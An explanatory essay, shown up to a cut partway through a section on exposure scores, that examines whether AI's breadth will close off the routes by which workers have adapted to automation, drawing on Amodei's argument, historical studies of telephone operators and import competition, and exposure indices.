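# Does AI's Breadth Close Off the Ways Workers Have Adjusted to New Technology?

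## What does the claim say, and which routes would have to close?

Technological unemployment is the loss of paid work when machines take over what people used to do. John Maynard Keynes wrote about it in 1930, but so far the long-run record has not supported fears of it. Some 250 years ago, about 90 per cent of Americans lived on farms. The share is now in the low single digits. As threshers and tractors reduced the need for farm workers, people moved into factories and later into offices. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, cites these figures in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* to argue that AI will probably break the pattern.

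The argument depends on generality, or breadth, which is the range of human tasks that one technology can perform. A threshing machine only threshes, but an AI system that drafts, calculates, programs and answers customers could take over a worker's job and also the jobs that worker would naturally turn to next. Judging this claim first requires knowing how workers have adjusted to new technology in the past.

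### Five routes

An adjustment route is a way for a worker, or the workforce over time, to find other paid work after a technology takes over existing tasks. There are five main routes.

1. Doing more of the remaining tasks in the same job. A farmer who buys a threshing machine stops threshing by hand and works more land.
2. Moving to a similar job, meaning one that draws on the same skills, so that the switch costs little pay. A junior analyst at a bank takes a post at a consulting firm.
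3. Changing sector. A farm labourer goes to work in a textile mill.
4. Retraining. A bookkeeper who loses work to accounting software qualifies as a nurse.
5. Entering new work, in an occupation that did not exist before the technology spread. A typesetter becomes a web designer.

The routes overlap, since a labourer who takes a mill job also has to learn new skills, and mill work was once new. They also operate on different scales, so a workforce can adjust even though many of the people who lost their jobs do not, if school-leavers fill the new occupations and older workers stop looking for work.

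### Why the routes have stayed open

Economists usually explain the record by treating an occupation as a bundle of tasks, some of which machines take over. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) describes three effects that together determine what happens to employment. The displacement effect occurs when machines do tasks that people did, so the same output needs less labour. The productivity effect raises demand for labour in tasks that machines do not perform, because output becomes cheaper and customers buy more of it or spend the savings elsewhere. The reinstatement effect brings labour back into production through new tasks in which people have an advantage.

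The gains don't necessarily match the loss. Suppose machines take over nine-tenths of the work of making a product. Each worker can then produce ten times as much by doing only the remaining tenth. Employment holds steady if sales grow tenfold, but if sales only quadruple, a firm that had ten workers needs four. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives an example in which four self-service checkouts and one supervisor replace four cashiers, so output per worker rises while employment falls. Acemoglu and Restrepo themselves attribute three decades of slower employment growth partly to faster displacement and weaker reinstatement.

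Each route depends on one or more of these effects. Cheaper output sustains demand for a job's remaining tasks and creates openings in other sectors, while reinstatement creates new work. Workers reach whatever demand is left by moving to similar jobs or retraining. The claim about AI's breadth is that displacement would spread into the tasks on which the other two effects depend.

### Amodei's four reasons

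Amodei accepts the standard account for farming and agrees that there is no fixed quantity of work. But he would "bet pretty strongly against" a repeat. Much of his case concerns what he calls powerful AI, a system stronger than those of early 2026. It would be more capable than a Nobel laureate in most fields, do whatever a person can do at a computer, work alone for days or weeks, and run in millions of copies. He thought it might be one or two years away, but could be much further off.

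His first point is about speed. He writes that within two years models went from barely completing a line of code to writing all or nearly all of some engineers' code, and that workers and labour markets do not adapt that quickly. He concludes that this speed makes the transition unusually painful but does not by itself prevent employment from recovering.

Amodei's second reason is cognitive breadth. Entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law require different knowledge but similar general abilities. If a technology disrupted only one of these fields, its junior staff could move to the other two, but AI may disrupt all three at once. He also makes a stronger claim. Farmers could learn to operate factory machines, but he expects AI to be good even at the new jobs that automation normally creates, because it is becoming "a general labor substitute for humans". He argues that computers,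 though also general machines, did not end employment because on their own they cannot do most of what human minds do.

Amodei's third reason is that AI seems to be advancing from the bottom of the ability ladder to the top. In coding it has gone from mediocre to very strong, and the same seems to be happening now in office work generally. If AI keeps to this pattern, it would affect people of lower general ability in every trade, and learning a new trade would not protect them. He fears an "underclass" of people who are unemployed or very badly paid. Computers may already have favoured skilled workers to a lesser degree, though he notes that economists dispute this.

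Last, AI developers can close the kind of gap that earlier machines left for workers. Someone has to load raw material into a widget machine, and if loading takes one per cent of the old effort, the same workers can turn out a hundred times as many widgets. AI companies, however, record where each model fails, collect tasks that exhibit the failure and train the next model on them. Image generators once drew hands with the wrong number of fingers, which many users took for a permanent flaw. Amodei says developers fix nearly every such weakness quickly, often within a few months.

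Speed alone would give a bad transition, but the claim of lasting harm rests on breadth and gap-filling. For these, Amodei argues mostly from what models can do, as seen from inside a company that builds them. He uses finance, consulting and law as an illustration, but does not measure how easily people move among them or how many other jobs would suit the same graduates. He also concedes that AI's strengths and weaknesses differ from a person's, then supposes that the difference may not matter because models are advancing "fairly uniformly". That is a factual claim, and much of his argument depends on it.

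### Earlier versions

The idea predates today's chatbots. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) observe that mechanisation took over much physical labour and information technology much routine data processing, but that each wave left large areas of work which only people could do. They then describe two opinions about AI: that it is the latest such wave, or that it is the culmination, with human labour at risk of obsolescence in every domain. Their 2018 conference slides, *Artificial Intelligence, Worker-Replacing Technological Change and Income Distribution*, call those who see nothing special in AI "techno-pessimists". The "techno-optimists" are optimistic about the machines, and expect AI to replace people in thinking, the last field where people have the edge. Korinek and Stiglitz added that AI had clearly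 not reached that point.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, state the second opinion more firmly. They argue that earlier technologies made people more efficient or automated narrow tasks such as weaving, washing and arithmetic. A calculator still needed someone who understood which sum to do, but AI can increasingly work that out too. They cite Korinek and Stiglitz for the contrast, though the two economists presented it as one side of an open question, while judging AI more likely to replace labour than to assist it. Kulveit and colleagues also have a different purpose, as they care about wages because wages give most people a say in what the economy produces. They also argue, as Amodei does not, that once people and firms expect AI to master a skill, they have less reason to invest in learning it, so retraining could weaken before any machine can do the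 job.

### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up. Researchers often estimate it from O\*NET, the US Labor Department's database of each occupation's tasks, skills and abilities. Capability is what AI can do, which is best measured by testing. Adoption is how much employers use AI. Displacement is the resulting loss of jobs or hours.

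Most of a payroll clerk's tasks may be ones that software could handle, which makes the clerk's exposure high. Whether a given model handles them well enough is a question of capability, and the answer depends on the standard. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers graded AI output on thousands of text-based tasks and rated 60 per cent of it usable without edits and 27 per cent better than an average worker's. Even if the model is good enough, the employer may not buy it. If the employer does, the clerk may lose the job, or may keep it and spend the week on disputed payslips.

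High exposure is therefore weak evidence of coming job loss. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, classed one in four jobs worldwide as exposed in 2025, and its *One in four jobs at risk of being transformed by GenAI* described transformation as likelier than replacement. Software development is among the most exposed occupations, yet SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, found that online postings for developers were growing faster than those for other occupations. Tawil treats exposure estimates as an upper bound on what AI could automate, but this holds only for the models the researchers had in mind, since a better model would raise that bound.

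Public statistics measure AI adoption poorly. The main US government survey asks firms a yes-or-no question about whether they use AI, which gives little information about how much work it does for them.

### Five premises

With those terms fixed, the argument breaks into five claims, each of which evidence can support or undermine.

1. AI reaches many occupations at once. If it reached few, displaced workers could go almost anywhere else. Exposure indices bear on this, and the ILO's is less dramatic than its headline: as Párraga Pérez (2025), in *Generative AI and Jobs A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure*, summarises it, only 3.3 per cent of workers are in the most exposed category.
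2. Its abilities in those occupations rise together. Where they do not, people keep the tasks that AI does badly, and the route inside the existing job stays open. Tests of performance across many kinds of work are the relevant evidence. Mertens and colleagues find broad and steady gains, but they chose tasks in which a language model could plausibly save time, so their result does not extend to the rest of the economy.
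3. The likely destinations are hit too. This would close off similar jobs, and would spoil retraining and changes of sector wherever the new job is as exposed as the old. Studies of job switching test it. Fan (2025), in *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies*, estimates that workers win back only about a fifth of the wages they lose to automation and AI by changing occupation, because each technology strikes jobs that need similar skills.
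4. AI can also do the new work. The economist Anton Korinek told Transformer, for *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs*, that machines would learn any newly invented jobs better than people could, leaving "nothing to switch to". Direct evidence is scarce here, because, as Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* points out, studies naturally cover occupations that already exist. The history of new occupations helps, and so do models of an economy in which AI can do everything.
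5. All this outpaces workers' movement. Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at Carnegie, described the danger to Transformer as AI "chasing everyone who's chasing jobs". Data on hiring, retraining and exits from work bear on it, as do simulations that change the speed of adoption and hold all else equal.

If AI spread quickly and affected many kinds of work, including the jobs displaced workers would move to, that would be enough for a severe shock, even if people kept an advantage in work nobody has yet invented. For a lasting fall in the demand for labour, AI would also have to take that new work, and keep taking it. Korinek and Stiglitz similarly distinguish two kinds of technological unemployment. One is transitional, when jobs vanish faster than people find others. The other persists because wages do not fall far enough for employers to hire everyone, for instance because staff work less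 hard when they think their pay is unfair.

A disruption that is temporary for the economy may still end some workers' careers. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models two transitions that end with the same amount of automation. Adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent of its eventual level in one and 4.4 years in the other. Retraining places are limited, so the faster transition creates a longer queue, and some of those waiting give up. The share of displaced workers who leave the labour force for good is 8 per cent in the slower transition and 26 per cent in the faster one. These figures are outputs of a calibrated model, not forecasts.

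In the early years, a temporary shock and a lasting fall in demand for labour would look much alike, since either could cause unemployment among exposed workers. Later, they would differ in their effects on pay and on the share of national income that goes to labour. Kulveit and colleagues put that share at around 60 per cent in the United States for over a century. Once people have moved, it should be roughly back to that level after a temporary shock, but not after a lasting fall in demand.

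### Who believes what

The dispute is less clear-cut than Transformer's division between AI builders and labour economists, since Korinek is an economist and Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist with reason to favour AI, expects record job growth. Tawil instead groups people by what they expect, calling them the alarmed, the patient and the excited.

Those who are alarmed, including Amodei and Korinek, think AI will replace a large part of white-collar labour over roughly a decade. They expect models to master most tasks in most professions, employers to adopt them quickly, and too few new jobs to make up for those lost. Those who are more patient, including Acemoglu and the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expect displacement to take several decades or longer. They point to long, complicated tasks that AI fails, to errors that mean someone has to check all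 its work, and to how slowly firms reorganise. Factories, for example, took more than forty years to make full use of electricity.

People excited about AI expect it to create more work than it removes, through new tasks in existing jobs, new kinds of business, and a shift in spending towards care, hospitality and other in-person work. Andreessen thinks this will happen through markets alone. The economists David Autor and Erik Brynjolfsson think it is possible but far from assured, and that it depends on how firms and governments use the technology.

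Of the five premises, the patient mainly doubt that abilities rise together and that change outruns adjustment, while the excited mainly doubt that AI will take the destinations and the new work. Someone could share both sets of doubts, or hold one now and drop it later. The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (January 2026) found that the evidence did not yet settle many of the questions that matter most for policy. Tawil adds that the camps could be right in turn, with slow adoption proving the patient right until a research breakthrough removes the obstacles they had counted on.

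## How did workers move when earlier technologies took their jobs?

People who are alarmed, patient or excited about AI all cite the same economic history, usually its national totals, which show that the workforce adjusted. About 41 per cent of American workers farmed in 1900, 16 per cent in 1945, 4 per cent in 1970 and 2 per cent in 2000, according to White House figures in Quartz's *Every automation wave in history created more jobs than it destroyed*. Growth in other jobs more than made up for the decline. In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson set up a commission on automation, which recommended a guaranteed minimum income to support workers through the coming wave. *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* (Deming, Ong and Summers, 2024) points out that a substantially larger share of the population has a job now than in 1964.

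### What the national totals measure

A farm share of this kind is the number of people who report working as farmers or farm labourers divided by the number of all workers, so it can fall without any farmer changing jobs. Between 1950 and 2000 the number of self-employed and family farmworkers fell from 7.6 million to 2.06 million, or about 23 per cent a decade. If people stay in an occupation for forty years, roughly a quarter of them retire each decade. Farming could therefore have shrunk at about that pace even if nobody had left in mid-career, as long as few young people replaced those who retired. Many farmers did leave for jobs in town, but the national share does not distinguish them from farmers' children who never took up farming.

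Deming and colleagues wanted a measure that covered every kind of work. They sorted the jobs in US census returns since 1880 into 20 broad groups and calculated each group's share of employment at the start and end of each decade. Their index, which they call churn, adds up the changes and ignores whether each is a rise or a fall:

churn = sum over all groups of |share at end − share at start|

Sales jobs, for example, fell from 10.8 to 9.1 per cent of employment between 2012 and 2022, contributing 1.7 points to churn, while business occupations rose from 4.4 to 5.8 per cent, contributing 1.4. Any share that one group loses is gained by others, so it appears twice in the sum. A churn of 10 points therefore means that a net 5 per cent of employment has moved between groups.

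The years from 1940 to 1970 were the most turbulent in the series. Farming's share of jobs fell by more than 13 percentage points, transport's fell from 15 to 8 per cent as cars displaced railways, and clerical and professional work grew quickly. The calmest period was 1990 to 2017, when computers reached most workplaces. Churn then rose, and from 2010 to 2022 it was higher than in any period since the 1970s. That period includes the pandemic, and Deming and colleagues leave open whether the faster pace will last.

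These results weaken one part of the case that AI is different, because the United States has already absorbed faster occupational change than it saw in the computer age. But people who left farming after 1940, or whose parents did, could go into construction, clerical or professional work, which were all expanding. The churn index also doesn't count the move to a town that leaving the land usually required, or job changes within one of the 20 groups. And national churn can be low while some workers are hit hard. The years when Chinese imports hurt American factory towns most fall within the period of lowest churn.

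New work is harder to count, because official statistics group jobs into a few hundred occupations that are too broad to show it. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *New Frontiers*, looked for it in the index of about 30,000 job titles that census clerks use to classify what people write on their forms. When clerks keep finding a title that fits nothing in the index, their managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. The economists compared successive editions up to 2018 and excluded rewordings such as "software applications developer", since "software developer" was already listed. The new titles they counted include airplane designer in 1950, mental-health counsellor in 1970, and both wind turbine technician and sommelier in 2010.

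They estimate that about 60 per cent of Americans at work in 2018 had job titles added since 1940. The share was 74 per cent among professionals and 46 per cent in production work. *The End of Work?* (2026), an essay from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, cites a Goldman Sachs interpretation of this research that attributes more than 85 per cent of net job growth over eight decades to new occupations.

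Both figures are rougher than they look. The Census Bureau does not publish how many people hold each title, so Autor and colleagues assumed that if 40 per cent of an occupation's titles were new, 40 per cent of its workers held them. Returns from 1940, which do record individual titles, only partly support this assumption. Occupations with more new titles did have more people holding them, but the increase was less than one for one. The titles are also specialities within occupations, and many describe old activities, such as serving wine or caring for fingernails, that had become common enough to list in the census index.

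For AI, where the new job titles came from matters more than how many there were. Autor and colleagues compared the text of US patents from 1920 to 2018 with two descriptions of each occupation. They classed a patent as automation if it resembled the tasks that workers performed, because the invention could do those tasks. An automatic mail-processing machine, for example, was matched with mail handlers. Patents that resembled what the occupation produced were classed as augmentation, such as a new method of strengthening fingernails, which gave manicurists more to sell. New titles appeared in occupations with heavy augmentation. Automation did not predict new titles, and it reduced employment in the occupations it affected. The results held when the economists used only the automation and augmentation that they could trace to breakthroughs two decades earlier, which makes it less likely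 that labour-market conditions were driving the inventions.

So whether new work appears when machines take over old work depends on other inventions and on customer demand. New job titles appeared faster in occupations where population change had raised demand, and more slowly where Chinese imports had cut it. Autor and colleagues also found signs that automation has reduced demand for labour more strongly since 1980 than before, with no matching gain from augmentation, though they warn that their measures are too coarse to confirm this. Before 1980, much of the new work was middle-paid factory and clerical work. Since then, most of it has gone to professionals, and people without a college education have found it mainly in low-paid personal and health services.

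### The telephone operators

None of these series tracks individuals from one job to the next. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) does this for telephone operators, an occupation that machines almost eliminated. In 1920 AT&T, the main American telephone company, was the country's largest employer. Its operators, nearly all young, white, American-born women, connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Mechanical switching let callers dial for themselves. AT&T's regional companies introduced it one city at a time, and by 1940 it covered more than half of the network. Similar places switched at very different dates. Lawrence, Massachusetts, adopted dialling in 1924, and Lowell, ten miles away, did so in 1939.

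Feigenbaum and Gross used that variation in timing. They studied 2,846 cities that had no more than 100,000 people in 1920, of which 261 changed over by 1940, with complete census returns from 1910 to 1940. To follow individual operators, they had to find the same women in the census ten years later, which is difficult because most women changed their surname when they married. They linked the records using family trees from the genealogy service FamilySearch, then compared operators in cities that had changed over with operators elsewhere, and compared both with other working women of similar age and family circumstances from the same neighbourhoods.

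Ten years later, operators whose city had converted were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators, a drop of about a third from the usual rate. Very few had found another job in the telephone industry or at a company's private switchboard. Women who were over 25 at the start did worst and were about 7 points less likely to have any job. Among women who were still working, those from converted cities were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paid occupation, and typical pay in their occupations was around 5 per cent lower. Older operators were also more likely to have moved away. These averages include many women who would soon have left paid work anyway, so the loss to an operator who had wanted a career was larger.

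In a survey at the time, the Women's Bureau of the US Department of Labor found a similar pattern among 78 operators in two cities a year after they lost their jobs. The telephone company had taken 18 of them back, and 33 had found work in other industries, in shops, offices and factories. Many had spent time unemployed and then earned less than before.

Girls who reached working age after the change found fewer operators' jobs, but the share of them in work did not fall. The number of operators aged 16 to 25 fell by 50 to 80 per cent as soon as a city changed over. This removed nearly 2 per cent of the jobs held by young, white, American-born women and, because turnover was high, may have closed off a first job for 10 to 15 per cent of the largest age groups. The estimated effect on the share of these young women in work is almost exactly zero, although it is not precise enough to rule out,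 at the 95 per cent confidence level, a fall as large as the loss of operators' jobs.

Young women moved into other jobs as telephone operators' share of their employment fell by 1.5 percentage points. The share in secretarial work rose by about half a point, and the share in restaurant work rose by 0.8. Women in their early twenties tended to find secretarial jobs at similar pay, while teenagers more often waited tables and earned less.

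Cheaper telephone calls did not create these jobs. AT&T's companies usually raised their rates when they switched to dialling, which saved a business less than an hour and a half a year per telephone. Feigenbaum and Gross conclude that employers in other fields found work for young women whom the telephone company no longer hired. Most of the extra secretarial work appeared in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. Doctors, for example, hired stenographers to write up patient notes. The economists found no sign that wages fell in these occupations, but their data could not rule out a change of 10 per cent either way.

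### Losses across the workforce

Telephone operators were an unusual group in an era when most women did not expect a long career. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023), in *Technology and Labor Displacement*, cover a wide range of occupations and a more recent period. They scored how closely the text of breakthrough patents matched each occupation's tasks. They classed inventions that resembled the routine tasks as labour-saving and those that resembled the non-routine tasks as labour-augmenting. They linked these scores to US Social Security earnings records for 1978 to 2016, which follow people even when they change employer, industry or occupation.

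Workers at the 90th percentile of exposure to labour-saving inventions earned 2.2 to 2.9 per cent less over the next five years than workers of the same age, with similar past earnings, in the middle of the range. The Great Recession, by comparison, cut average five-year earnings growth by 5.2 percentage points from peak to trough. More than half of the loss came from people who changed employer while taking a large pay cut, so a minority of workers bore much of it. The losses affected manual and office workers, with and without degrees. Data on average pay in each occupation miss most of the loss, implying a fall of only 0.4 per cent over five years, because the mix of people in an occupation changes as some leave.

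Labour-augmenting inventions raised total pay in the most exposed jobs but, less expectedly, lowered the earnings of workers who already held them. In jobs at the 90th percentile of exposure, total pay rose by about 9 per cent over a decade relative to jobs in the middle, mostly because employers hired more people. Workers already in those jobs earned 1 to 1.7 per cent less over five years, and the older and better-paid among them lost most. Kogan and colleagues infer that skill in an old method loses value when a new method arrives. New entrants earned 2.4 to 4.1 per cent more than similar incumbents had earned before, but this result comes from a small sample of people who chose to enter, so some of their gain may reflect who they were. The evidence for incumbents' losses is much firmer.

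Import competition makes a useful comparison because it destroyed jobs quickly without any new machine in the workplace. After China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, its exports to the United States surged. In *Places versus people*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) linked individual workers' records from 2000 to 2019 and compared commuting zones, areas where people both live and work, by how much imports grew in the goods each zone made. They report the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure, roughly the gap between an average area and one hit clearly harder than most.

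*Labor Market Adaptation to Rising Import Competition*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that employment in areas exposed to import competition fell at first but began to recover after about 2009. By 2019 it had grown by about 2 per cent of the original working-age population relative to other areas. Much of the new work was in shops, health care and schools. More than half of the relative gain was in jobs in the bottom third of the pay range.

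Former factory workers played little part in this recovery, which came almost entirely from young adults and from immigrants taking their first American jobs, as Autor and colleagues report in the abstract of the same study. Among people who worked in manufacturing in 2000, exposure cut the employment rate by nearly 1 percentage point by 2010. Most of that gap had closed by 2019, but their earnings did not fully recover. Exposure raised the share who had moved into other sectors in the same area by about 2.5 points, often for less pay. It also made workers 1.6 points less likely to hold a job in another area, and most stayed where they were as they aged. Economists had expected people to leave hard-hit areas, which would have spread the damage more thinly. Other research links lasting local decline of this kind to higher mortality, child poverty and political extremism.

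Some men stopped working altogether. Erik Hurst, an economist at the University of Chicago's business school, puts the number at about 2 million over the past 25 years, as manufacturing shrank. Chicago Booth's *Industrial Revolution to AI*, an account of a public talk, describes a slow decline outside recessions, with no neighbouring industry able to absorb the workers. Hurst contrasts these men with the farm workers whom tractors displaced at a time when factories were hiring and the gap in skills between farm and factory was small. The account does not explain how he arrived at 2 million, and the figure does not show how many of the men left work because a factory job had gone. Leaving work does not seem to have been the usual outcome, since most exposed factory workers in the import study stayed in the labour market on worse terms.

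### Routes that opened for other people

In all of these cases an occupation, a city or an industry could recover while many of the people who had lost out did not. Part of the reason is that an occupation can shrink because fewer young people enter it. In areas exposed to Chinese imports, young people who no longer went into the better-paid factory industries account for most of the fall in manufacturing jobs. They had no factory skills to lose and could choose their education and first job to suit the new conditions. A 45-year-old machinist who changes sector loses the pay that came with years of experience, and may have a house that is hard to sell and no time to retrain. Changing sector, retraining and entering new work are therefore much easier for someone who has not yet started a career.

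Kogan and colleagues found that workers' losses from labour-saving inventions depended on whether they already held the affected job, and that younger and older incumbents lost about the same amount.

The next generation did not gain evenly either. In the import study, the drop in young people entering manufacturing was entirely among those without a college degree, and the rise in young people entering other sectors was entirely among those with one. The rise offset the drop in the local totals, but the new jobs did not go to the school-leavers who would once have gone into factories.

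Germany is a counter-example. Kogan and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Wolfgang Dauth and co-authors, which found that automation there raised the earnings of incumbents and harmed new entrants. This may be because German firms cut jobs by not hiring rather than by dismissing people. If employers responded to AI in the same way, school-leavers and graduates would bear the first losses, and the American finding that later cohorts adapt would be less reassuring for them.

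### Broad reach, limited abilities

Amodei's contrast between AI and a threshing machine makes earlier technology look narrower than it was. The thresher was one use of steam power, which also drove factories and trains. Deming and colleagues class steam, electricity and digital computing as general-purpose technologies, meaning they are widely used, keep improving, and make further inventions possible in many fields. Electricity supplied 10 per cent of the power in American manufacturing in 1900 and 80 per cent in 1930. By 1993 almost half of American workers used a computer keyboard. If breadth means reaching most sectors of the economy, AI is not the first broad technology.

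Mechanisation and information technology were much more limited in the abilities they replaced, as Korinek and Stiglitz observed. Conventional software follows instructions written by a programmer, so it could take over only work for which people could state the rules, such as calculation and filing. According to Quartz, workers who lost such tasks could move to others that needed judgement, creativity or a tolerance for ambiguity. Machine learning removes one of the limits on software, because it infers patterns from examples and does not need anyone to state the rules. Hurst and a colleague, Sanjog Misra, make a simpler distinction, that earlier machines replaced physical labour and AI replaces mental labour. This overstates the difference, because earlier technologies also replaced bookkeeping, which is mental labour.

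Technology has also cut jobs in occupations that workers had earlier turned to. Secretarial work took in many of the young women who would otherwise have become telephone operators, but decades later software took over much of it. Secretaries, typists and similar staff fell from 5.8 per cent of American jobs in 1990 to 2.2 per cent in 2024. Retail, which provided many of the new jobs in areas exposed to Chinese imports, lost 850,000 sales workers nationally between 2013 and 2023, and Deming and colleagues think online selling is the likely cause. The decline in secretarial work came half a century after the dial telephone, however, which is longer than most working lives.

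Those long intervals are the main historical reason to expect AI's effects to come slowly. Steam-powered threshing raised productivity more than a hundredfold, yet took about half a century to spread after the 1860s. Twenty years after Thomas Edison's light bulb, only 3 per cent of American homes had electric lighting. Deming and colleagues conclude that any disruption from AI will also happen over many decades. Part of the old delay may not recur, because firms can use AI on computers and networks they already own.

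Organizational obstacles also contributed to the delay. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross explain why AT&T took nearly a century to automate a single narrow task. Call switching was tied to nearly everything else the company did, so AT&T had to adapt the business and the machinery to each other before it could begin. AEI sees a similar obstacle for AI. A programmer can start using a coding tool at once, but a large company first has to get through legal and security reviews, find a budget, change how teams work and train thousands of people. Slow national adoption does little to protect a particular worker, however. In each city that automated its switching, most of the junior operators' jobs disappeared almost at once.

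A technology that could replace most human abilities would change the conditions under which workers recovered in the past. Every estimate of recovery here compares people or places that a shock hit with others that it missed. Cities that lost operator jobs still had law firms and doctors' surgeries that wanted typists, and factory towns still had hospitals and schools. Kogan and colleagues found that when inventions made an industry more productive, its workers whose tasks the inventions did not affect earned more. If an invention affected almost everyone's tasks, few people could gain in that way.

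The count of new job titles has a similar limit. It shows that inventions and changing demand have kept creating new tasks for eighty years. But people got those tasks because no machine could do them as well or as cheaply, so the count doesn't show who would do the work if a machine could.

The closest historical parallel is the Great Depression, when a slump closed off the other jobs that workers could have moved into. Feigenbaum and Gross found that in cities where the first years of the Depression were most severe, young women's employment did fall after the change to dialling, and the deeper the slump, the worse the effect. Cities that depended on manufacturing, which then hired mostly men, also adjusted less well. Elsewhere, young women who could no longer become operators found work because other local employers wanted to hire people like them. The Depression removed that demand for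 some years. AI that could do both operators' and typists' work would remove it for as long as AI cost less than hiring people.

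## How many occupations does AI reach at once?

When automatic dialling eliminated telephone operators' jobs, young women could turn to typing or waiting tables because the new equipment did only one kind of work. The argument that AI closes off such moves has as its first premise that AI reaches many occupations at once. Economists measure this reach with exposure scores, and their headline estimates of the share of workers exposed range from about 3 per cent to 80 per cent. Much of that range comes from differences in how they define exposure and add it up.

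### How researchers build an exposure score

O\*NET breaks about 1,000 American occupations down into some 19,000 tasks. Researchers rate how much AI could speed up each task in an occupation, then average the ratings. The best-known rating rule comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). A task gets a 1 if a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality. It gets a 0.5 if the model could do this only with extra software built around it, and a 0 otherwise.

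Take a dental receptionist with five tasks. The ratings and the shares of the working week here are invented.

| Task | Share of time | Rating | Share × rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing letters and reminders to patients | 15% | 1 | 0.150 |
| Booking and changing appointments | 30% | 0.5 | 0.150 |
| Checking insurance and sending claims | 25% | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Greeting patients and calming anxious ones | 20% | 0 | 0 |
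| Tidying and stocking the waiting room | 10% | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 0.425, so the receptionist's exposure is 42.5 per cent. This figure depends heavily on the two tasks rated 0.5, which rely on software that dental practices may or may not buy. For the same job and AI model, someone who expects no practice to buy it would count both tasks as 0 and get 15 per cent, while someone who expects every practice to buy it would count both as 1 and get 70 per cent.

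Eloundou and colleagues had both people and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, do the rating. They specified what models of the time could do, such as summarising a medium-length document, and what they could not do, such as repairing equipment. They found that about 80 per cent of American workers were in jobs where the language models of early 2023 could affect at least a tenth of the tasks, and about 19 per cent were in jobs where they could affect at least half (quoted in Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *The Jagged Global Economy*). Better models have probably raised both figures since.

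### Newer counts

The ILO's 2025 index covers the whole world. Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and jobs*, needed a new list of tasks for it because the international classification of occupations lacks a detailed one. They took 29,753 tasks from Polish occupational data and collected ratings from 1,640 workers on a sample of 2,861 tasks. Experts reviewed the ratings, and the researchers then trained a model to predict scores for all the tasks.

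The headline figure of one job in four is an average over very different labour markets. According to Aix-Marseille University's *Generative AI and Jobs*, a summary of the index, the share is 11 per cent of employment in low-income countries and 34 per cent in high-income ones. Murugan and colleagues applied the ILO scores to 141 countries and found that the share of white-collar jobs alone accounts for 91 per cent of the differences in exposure between them. Office and knowledge work makes up 61 per cent of employment in the United States and 14 per cent in India. Some of this pattern follows from their method, which gives an occupation the same score in every country, but it still means AI's reach is broad mainly where office work is common.

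Those indices cover generative AI, mostly language models. The OECD, an organisation of mostly high-income countries, included robots and machine vision in *The OECD AI Exposure Measure* (2026). It scores each occupation by the gap between what the job requires and what AI can do in nine domains, so a smaller gap means higher exposure. The domains, listed in Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, include language, social interaction, problem-solving, creativity, vision and the manipulation of objects. The OECD rates AI in each domain on a five-level scale that ends at full human equivalence, and its first ratings, finalised in November 2024, put AI between levels 2 and 3. If the 2026 gaps still depend on those ratings, they are too wide for today's systems.

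In *Labor market impacts of AI*, a study for Anthropic, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) asked how much of the possible speed-up had reached workplaces. They began with the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues and checked which of the feasible tasks appeared often enough in work-related use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to be counted. A task counts in full if Claude does it automatically and by half if a person works on it with Claude. Suppose Claude writes the dental receptionist's letters unaided, helps with the insurance claims and plays no part in booking. Observed exposure is then 0.15 for the letters plus 0.125 for the claims, or 27.5 per cent.

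The researchers put possible exposure at 94 per cent and observed exposure at 33 per cent for computer and mathematical occupations. Coverage was much higher for some individual occupations, such as computer programmers (75 per cent) and data entry keyers (67 per cent). Thirty per cent of American workers, including cooks, motorcycle mechanics, lifeguards and bartenders, were in occupations with no coverage because their tasks appeared too rarely in the data to count.

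The US Bureau of Labor Statistics produced its own classification in August 2026 and announced it in *Employment Projections* (2026). TechInformed reports that the bureau combined three existing measures of what AI could do with two measures of how much it is used, and sorted occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure. These categories only rank occupations against each other, so they cannot show how many occupations AI reaches. Even if AI could do half of every job, some jobs would still be in the low category.

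### Which kinds of work

In *Working with AI*, Microsoft researchers Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) built another measure from 200,000 American conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot in the first nine months of 2024. They matched each conversation to general work activities, of which O\*NET has 332, and scored occupations on whether people used Copilot for the activities involved, how often it completed them and how much of each activity it could cover. The table sets their scores for single occupations beside the OECD's gaps for the groups those occupations belong to, which come from InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks* (2026).

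| Occupational group | Example | Copilot score (higher = more exposed) | OECD gap for the group (lower = more exposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | Customer service representatives | 0.44 | 0.8 |
| Production | Packaging machine operators | 0.02 | 2.0 |
| Food preparation and serving | Dishwashers | 0.02 | 2.5 |
| Sales | Telemarketers | 0.40 | 2.6 |
| Education | University business teachers | 0.37 | 5.8 |

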